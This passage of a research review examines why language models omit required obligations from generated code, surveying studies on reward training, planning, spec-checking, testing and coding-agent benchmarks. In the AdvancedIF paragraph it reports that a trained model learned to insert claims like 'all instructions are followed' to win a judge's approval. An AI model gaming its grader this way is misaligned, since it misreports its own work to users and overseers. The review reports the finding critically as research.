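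The training helped only at the higher levels, which suggests that the models became better at handling many constraints at once, since better-written answers alone should have helped at the lowest level too. But the gains are small in absolute terms. If there were 200 prompts per level, which would fit the percentages, Llama's improvement at level 4 was from 4 prompts to 13.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick by rewarding an answer only if a judge model found that it met every item on a rubric, a checklist written for that prompt. The share of test answers that met their whole rubric rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. It rose to only 53.6% when the reward was the share of items met.

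He and colleagues conclude that the all-or-nothing reward works better, but their detailed results are erratic. On complex instructions in a single prompt, the model trained with the partial reward scored 49.8%, well below the untrained model's 60.7%. On instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, it scored 64.4%, 8 points above the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward. They report an average of 55.7% for a mixture of the two rewards, but its three scores average 52.8%.

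Some of the 6.7-point gain may also come from answers that score better with the judge without following more instructions. In early experiments, the model learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. He and colleagues responded by training a better judge and adding two items to every rubric, one against such statements and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. On IFEval, where programs check whether answers follow the instructions, the score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%, though it had little room to rise.

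With an all-or-nothing reward, a model also learns nothing from a group of contracts that are all incomplete, because they all earn zero. This happens more often with complex programs. If a model met each of the escrow's 25 obligations 90% of the time, all eight contracts in a group would be incomplete about 55% of the time. With 50 obligations, that would rise to 96%. Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit to avoid this problem, but a contract that lacks only its deadline then still earns 96% of the full reward.

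In the experiments with RECAST and AdvancedIF, training reduced omissions without changing the models' architecture or adding a second pass, so at least some omissions can be avoided in a single pass. But the gains don't show that incomplete rewards caused the omissions, because training could also compensate for weak attention to the specification or for interference between requirements. A more direct experiment would be to train the same model on the same contracts with and without the early-refund test, then compare how many deadlines each version leaves out of new contracts.

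## Whether planning, checking and repeated passes recover the missing obligations

If models lose obligations because they write a program in one pass, then planning beforehand, checking afterwards or making another pass over the code should recover some of them. Researchers have tried all three, but the results are hard to use as evidence about the cause because most of these remedies also give the model new information, such as error messages, test results or more detail about the task. An improvement may come from that information rather than from the extra step. Few of the experiments counted omissions, and most measured compilation or the share of tests passed.

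### Writing a state machine before the contract

In FSM-SCG, the method for which Luo and colleagues built their dataset, the model first turns the requirements into a state machine. It writes this as a SmartFSM, a structured file with a general description and lists of states, variables, functions and events. A script checks the file, and the model rewrites it if the check fails. The model then writes the contract from the file and gets one round of compiler errors and one round of warnings from the Slither scanner.

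The script runs two checks. The format check requires the initial state and the target of every transition to be in the list of states, and every trigger to be in the list of events. The graph check requires a path from the initial state to every other state. It also requires the graph to contain a loop and forbids any transition from a state back to itself. Taken literally, the loop rule would reject the escrow contract, which never returns to an earlier state.

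Neither check compares the file with the requirements. If the model left out the Disputed state and the two functions that use it, the remaining states would still form a connected graph. A missing refund deadline would also go undetected, because the checks cover states and transitions but not the conditions attached to them.

The table shows how the share of contracts that compiled changed as Luo and colleagues added parts of the method. Fine-tuning means further training, here on examples from their own dataset.

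| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements straight to code | 36.9% | 54.6% |
| Plain Mealy machine first | 37.3% | 59.8% |
| SmartFSM first | 49.3% | 62.7% |
| SmartFSM and feedback | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| SmartFSM and fine-tuning | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| SmartFSM, feedback and fine-tuning | 95.1% | 93.6% |

For Llama, planning with a plain Mealy machine added only 0.4 percentage points. The SmartFSM added 12.4 points, probably because it also specifies the names of variables, functions and events, and inconsistent names often cause compilation errors. Fine-tuning made the largest difference, but the 1,000 test requirements came from the same dataset as the training examples, so it also taught the models the kind of contract they would be tested on.

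Luo and colleagues report compilation and security results but don't count omissions. The security results partly reflect compilation, because a contract that doesn't compile automatically gets a risk score of 10. Where researchers checked behavior, planning helped less. Writing the state machine first barely changed the average pass rate in LLM-FSM, and written plans made no consistent difference in Vasileva's experiments with many constraints.

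### Comparing the code with the specification

A plan doesn't help if the model misread the specification. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (Tian and Chen, 2026) proposes Specine, a method that looks for misreadings in the finished code.

In Specine, the model writes a program and, separately, a set of tests based only on the specification. If the program passes these tests and any examples that came with the task, Specine returns it. Otherwise, the model describes what the program does, working only from the code and using a fixed template. It then compares this description with the original specification, adds clarifications, for example about the purpose of the task, the output format or edge cases, and writes a new program. Specine keeps a clarification only if the new program passes more tests, and repeats the process up to ten times.

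If the refund function lacked its deadline, the description might be "The buyer can reclaim the money while the contract is Funded." Comparing that with the specification would make the missing deadline fairly easy to spot. But Specine writes this description only after a test has failed, so it would return the faulty contract if no test tried an early refund.

GPT-4o-mini solved 33.7% of 300 contest problems from the APPS collection in a single attempt, 49.0% with the best alternative method, and 56.3% with Specine. Across four models and five problem sets, the models solved about 30% more problems on average with Specine than with the strongest alternative.

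Comparing the code with the specification accounts for only part of this gain. When Tian and Chen replaced the description of the code with ordinary messages about failed tests, GPT-4o-mini still solved 52.0% of the APPS problems. So about 18 of the 23 points gained over a single attempt didn't depend on describing the code. Real tests also helped, because Tian and Chen moved three of each APPS problem's hidden tests into the set the method could use. Only 60% to 73% of the tests the models wrote themselves were correct.

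Tian and Chen did not count omissions, and contest problems usually require one difficult algorithm rather than many separate obligations. Their results show that a model can often fix a program once it has evidence that something is wrong, but not that it can find a missing obligation unprompted.

### Describing the behavior before writing the code

*ProgramBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild 200 command-line programs. For each one, it gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read. Hidden tests then compare the new program with the original.

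*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by GPT-5.5 to rebuild gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates. On its fourth turn, the agent read an index of all the tool's function groups. It never mentioned six of these groups again in the remaining 25 turns, and its program contained none of them, so 126 tests failed. The omission is unusually clear because the record shows that the model had received the list. The agent could also run and revise its code, so single-pass generation in the strict sense can't have been the cause.

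SpecFirst divides the work between two agents. One investigates the original program and writes a specification under six headings, including error patterns and edge cases. The other writes the code and can consult the specification throughout. The table compares this arrangement with a single agent that does both jobs.

| Model | Tests passed, single agent | Tests passed, SpecFirst | Extra cost |
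|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 130% |

With GPT-5.5, the number of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 3 to 13 out of 200.

The written specification may have helped the second agent remember what to implement, but the first agent also discovered more about the original program than the single agent did. With GPT-5.5, its trial runs covered 58.3% of the program's code, compared with 55.1% for the single agent. The extra spending may matter too. Chen and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the single agents always stopped on their own, long before their limit of 1,000 turns. But an agent that stops early might still improve its program if told to check its work, and the study didn't test this.

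The remaining failures are more informative about omissions. Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed tests by hand. The first agent had left the behavior out of the specification in only 5 cases. In 26, the specification was correct and complete, but the code didn't follow it. Some programs accepted an option but ignored it, and some listed a command in their help text but rejected it when a user tried it.

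So a model can have a correct written list of obligations and still leave some of them out of the program. Goel and colleagues suspected this kind of failure in *SmartEval*, but they couldn't separate it from mistakes in reading the specification. The SpecFirst sample is small and mixes omissions with other errors, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how often.

*BeSpec* (2026) applies a similar idea to incomplete specifications. The model predicts how a correct program should behave and links each prediction to a clause in the specification, which helps locate clauses that need repair.

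### Checking with a compiler

*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) measured the effect of compiler feedback alone. Sixteen models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, wrote C programs for 699 tasks. Each model worked once without a compiler and once with one, when it had up to five attempts and received the compiler's errors after each failure.

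Compilation rates rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 92.0% to 99.9%. The programs' similarity to the reference solutions hardly changed for most models, but similarity is a poor measure of correctness because a task can have many good solutions. Kjellberg and colleagues therefore also checked the programs for three tasks by hand, 48 in each condition.

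| Result | Without a compiler | With a compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 18 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 14 |

With the compiler, the models wrote 12 fewer incorrect programs but only 4 more correct ones. They also wrote 8 more partly correct programs, which were real attempts that lacked something crucial. The models wrote new first attempts in the second condition, so some of the changes are chance, and three tasks are too few for a precise estimate. We would still expect this pattern, because a compiler doesn't report missing obligations.

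Fixing only the compiler errors can make omissions harder to find, because the program no longer looks broken and may go into use with a required check missing. The gains from CycleGen, the method for industrial control programs, also came largely from getting more programs to compile.

### Giving the checker a list of rules

A checker can report that the escrow has no refund deadline only if it has that requirement to check against. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) tested how much access to the requirements matters. Claude models wrote small Python functions from short requests, such as splitting a sum of money or converting Roman numerals. Another model call wrote tests, and a repair step used any failures to revise the code. The researchers judged the final code with their own tests, which no model saw.

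In the main experiment, two models wrote 48 first drafts for eight tasks, and 30 of them were faulty. Most of the faults were missing checks on unusual or invalid inputs. The same drafts went through each kind of testing.

| How the model wrote its tests | Faulty drafts detected | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | none | 38% |
| From the request | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| From the request, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
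| From the request, with a reminder to test edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| One test for each rule in a full specification | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The content of the specification mattered much more than its format. When the tester received the rules as a checklist, its tests detected all 30 faulty drafts. When it received the same rules written as a paragraph, they detected 27. Removing the rules about invalid inputs from the checklist reduced detection to 6. When the tester received no rules and had to plan its own list of behaviors to test, its tests detected only 2.

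Repair also depended on having the rules. Tests written with the reminder about edge cases detected 18 faulty drafts, but only 11 of these ended up correct. Some tests checked for the wrong result. In another set of tasks, one function had to omit zero values from a duration, but the tester didn't have this rule and wrote a test that checked for "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h".

But these results don't directly measure how often a model omits obligations it was given, because the model that wrote the code received only the short request, which deliberately left out some of the rules. It could have inferred many of them, since a careful programmer would usually reject an invalid input, but the full specification still gave the repair step new information. The main experiment never gave the full specification to the model writing the code, so we can't tell how many faults that would have prevented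 in the first pass.

Haeri and Ghelichi also had each model reread and revise its code without any tests, which was not enough to fix the faults reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke three correct functions and fixed none, so its share of correct functions fell from 38% to 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 38% to 50%, and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 54%. If single-pass generation were the main cause of these faults, rereading should have helped more consistently.

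Even a complete list doesn't guarantee a useful test. One rule required a size of at least 1. The tester chose a size of 0, which the function already rejected, and so missed that it accepted −1. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) also found that coding agents struggle to write strong test suites from specifications.

### How well models notice what is absent

A reviewer that reads the refund function can point to a wrong line but not to a missing one. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify what was missing from a document. The models did poorly, and they did worse when less was missing. This suggests they would have particular trouble reviewing nearly complete programs, where there may be only one omission.

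In another test on the benchmark, marking each gap with a placeholder improved the results substantially. This fits an explanation based on attention, because a placeholder gives the model tokens to attend to where a deleted passage leaves none.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same difficulty in judges of AI-written medical notes. A panel checked the possible errors that the judges proposed and confirmed 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses, 24.6% of the alleged fabrications and only 6.1% of the alleged omissions. These rates don't show how many real omissions the judges overlooked, but they suggest that a judge's report of an omission is often wrong or hard to confirm, which is a reason for caution about *SmartEval*'s count of 847.

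Omissions are easier to find when there is a specification than in medical notes, where a reviewer can't put a placeholder in a gap without already knowing what is missing. Someone can turn the escrow's 25 obligations into 25 questions, such as "Which line rejects a refund before the deadline?" The model then has to look for something specific, and failing to find it is evidence of an omission. In the medical study, an automatic search for better judging instructions arrived at the same approach of having the judge go through a list.

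If the same model lists the obligations in the specification, the list could leave out the same obligation as the code. Someone would have to check the list, although a list of 25 short sentences is much easier to check than a program.

### Adding requirements one at a time

A user can introduce the requirements gradually instead of checking a finished program. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared this with a single request in *SWE-IF*. They attached five instructions to each of 2,195 Python problems. For the single request, the model received the problem and all five instructions together. In the gradual setting, it first solved the problem and then revised its solution five times, with one new instruction each time and the whole conversation still available.

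The instructions covered things like line length, documentation style and the number of branches in a function. Automatic checks showed whether the final code followed them, and the original tests showed whether it still worked. The table gives the results for three of the 31 models. "Loss" is the fall in the share of problems solved, relative to the share the model solved without any instructions, so a negative loss is an improvement.

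| Model and problems | All five followed, one request | All five followed, gradual | Loss, one request | Loss, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, practical | 34.4% | 48.5% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5, contest | 41.0% | 50.1% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, practical | 35.3% | 42.9% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, contest | 28.5% | 44.6% | 9.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude 4 Opus, practical | 46.8% | 42.1% | −2.1% | 3.8% |
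| Claude 4 Opus, contest | 35.2% | 43.7% | 9.0% | 2.3% |

Giving the models five instructions one at a time, instead of all at once, raised the share of programs that followed all five by up to 4.5 percentage points on the practical problems and by about 8 points on the contest problems, on average across all 31 models. This gives the single-pass explanation some support, because the instructions were the same in both settings.

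Gradual revision also tended to damage working code more than a single request did. On the practical problems, the average loss with five instructions was 9.31% for gradual revision and 5.76% for a single request. The difference was smaller on the contest problems, where both Claude models in the table lost less with gradual revision.

In the gradual setting, models followed the last instruction most reliably, as we would expect if later revisions sometimes undo earlier ones. A developer who added the escrow's caller checks, then its state checks and then its deadline would need to rerun the tests for the earlier guards after each change.

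Zhong and colleagues studied rules about style and code structure, so they did not measure whether programs left out guards or payments. Retrying without new requirements helped less in Vasileva's experiments, where models tended to fail on the same prompts each time.

### Agents with more structural requirements

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, asked agents to build the server for a blogging service. Every task required the same 19 operations, such as creating an article or deleting a comment, and the researchers tested them with 291 checks. The tasks differed in how the agent had to build the server. All of them specified a web framework, which is a standard set of components for building web programs. Some also required a particular code structure, a particular database, or a library for accessing the database.

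These structural requirements, such as "Store the data in PostgreSQL", specify how a program is built, whereas obligations in the sense used here, such as "Pay the buyer only after the deadline", specify what it does. Users might never notice which database a program uses. *Constraint decay* therefore tests whether adding structural requirements makes an agent worse at meeting the same behavioral obligations.

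The table shows the average share of checks passed by four of the combinations of agent software and model. The headings give the number of structural requirements beyond the framework.

| Agent software and model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
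| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |

Eight combinations passed more than half the checks without extra requirements. With all three extra requirements, their scores fell by an average of 30 percentage points. Programs that broke a structural rule automatically scored zero, but this explains little of the decline, since scores still fell by 28 points without that penalty.

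The number of requirements doesn't seem to be the main reason scores fell. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points on average, and requiring SQLite, a simpler database, lowered them by 14.3. The rule about arranging the code lowered them by 9.1, and requiring a database library had almost no effect. If the agents were simply overloaded with instructions, we would expect these drops to be more similar. Databases are hard to use correctly, and they add code that can go wrong. GPT-5.2's score even recovered from 27.1% to 48.0% when it received the third requirement, though each figure comes from only 12 runs.

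Omissions also seem to have been a small part of the problem. Dente and colleagues had a model classify the failed runs of two of the models. Incomplete implementation was the main fault in 9.3% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failures and in 3.6% of MiniMax-M2.5's 28. About 71% of both models' failures were logic errors, in which the server ran but behaved wrongly, often because of a faulty database query. Some of these errors could come from a missing condition, so the figures for incomplete implementation probably underestimate omissions, but they still don't suggest that omission was the main cause of failure.

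These agents could run their servers and revise the code for up to 200 or 300 steps. Even so, the combination that did best with all three requirements passed 78.6% of the checks but produced a fully correct program in only 8.3% of runs.

### Whole programs by the strongest models in late 2026

Early results on rebuilding whole programs were poor. The best model on the May 10 *ProgramBench* leaderboard, copied in *programbench original results* (2026), was Claude Opus 4.7, which fully rebuilt none of the 200 programs and passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of them. By June, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reported on a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which AI could rebuild entire programs without access to their source code.

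Neither benchmark measures only lost obligations, because a missing feature may be one that the agent never discovered. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that the documentation in *ProgramBench* contains only part of the specification. The agent has to find the rest by running the original program, and four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions on this.

Newer models still often fail to write complete programs. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard for coding agents reports separate "core solve" and "strict solve" scores. GPT-6 Astra scores up to 69.4% on core and 16.3% on strict, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores up to 74.0% and 14.3%. The gap suggests that these agents usually get the main behavior right but fail on something else, though the leaderboard doesn't separate omissions from other faults.

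The most encouraging results, from November, are in *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), which tested nine models on building 17 web products modeled on widely used software. Each agent received the specifications as 241 feature requests, about 14 per product, and added the features one after another. A second agent then carried out 544 test plans on the finished products in a browser. A build counted as fully working only if it passed every plan for its product.

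The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. On the eight public products, the share of fully working builds within one model family rose from 3% to 53% over three releases. The cost of a build fell by more than half over the same releases. None of the open-weight models delivered a fully working product.

Compounding explains much of the gap between 98% and 65%. Each product has 32 test plans on average. If a model passed each plan independently 98% of the time, it would pass all 32 in about 52% of builds (0.98³²). The best result, 65%, is higher, probably because failures cluster in some builds.

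Catasta works at Replit, which sells this kind of programming service and uses the benchmark to choose its models. The published results don't show how many failures were omissions. In *BOBA*, the study of agents working through long chains of changes, about one failure in seven was a missed requirement. If the same proportion applied here, the best model would miss a requirement in about 5% of builds. That is a rough guess, because the tasks are different and a single build can fail for several reasons.
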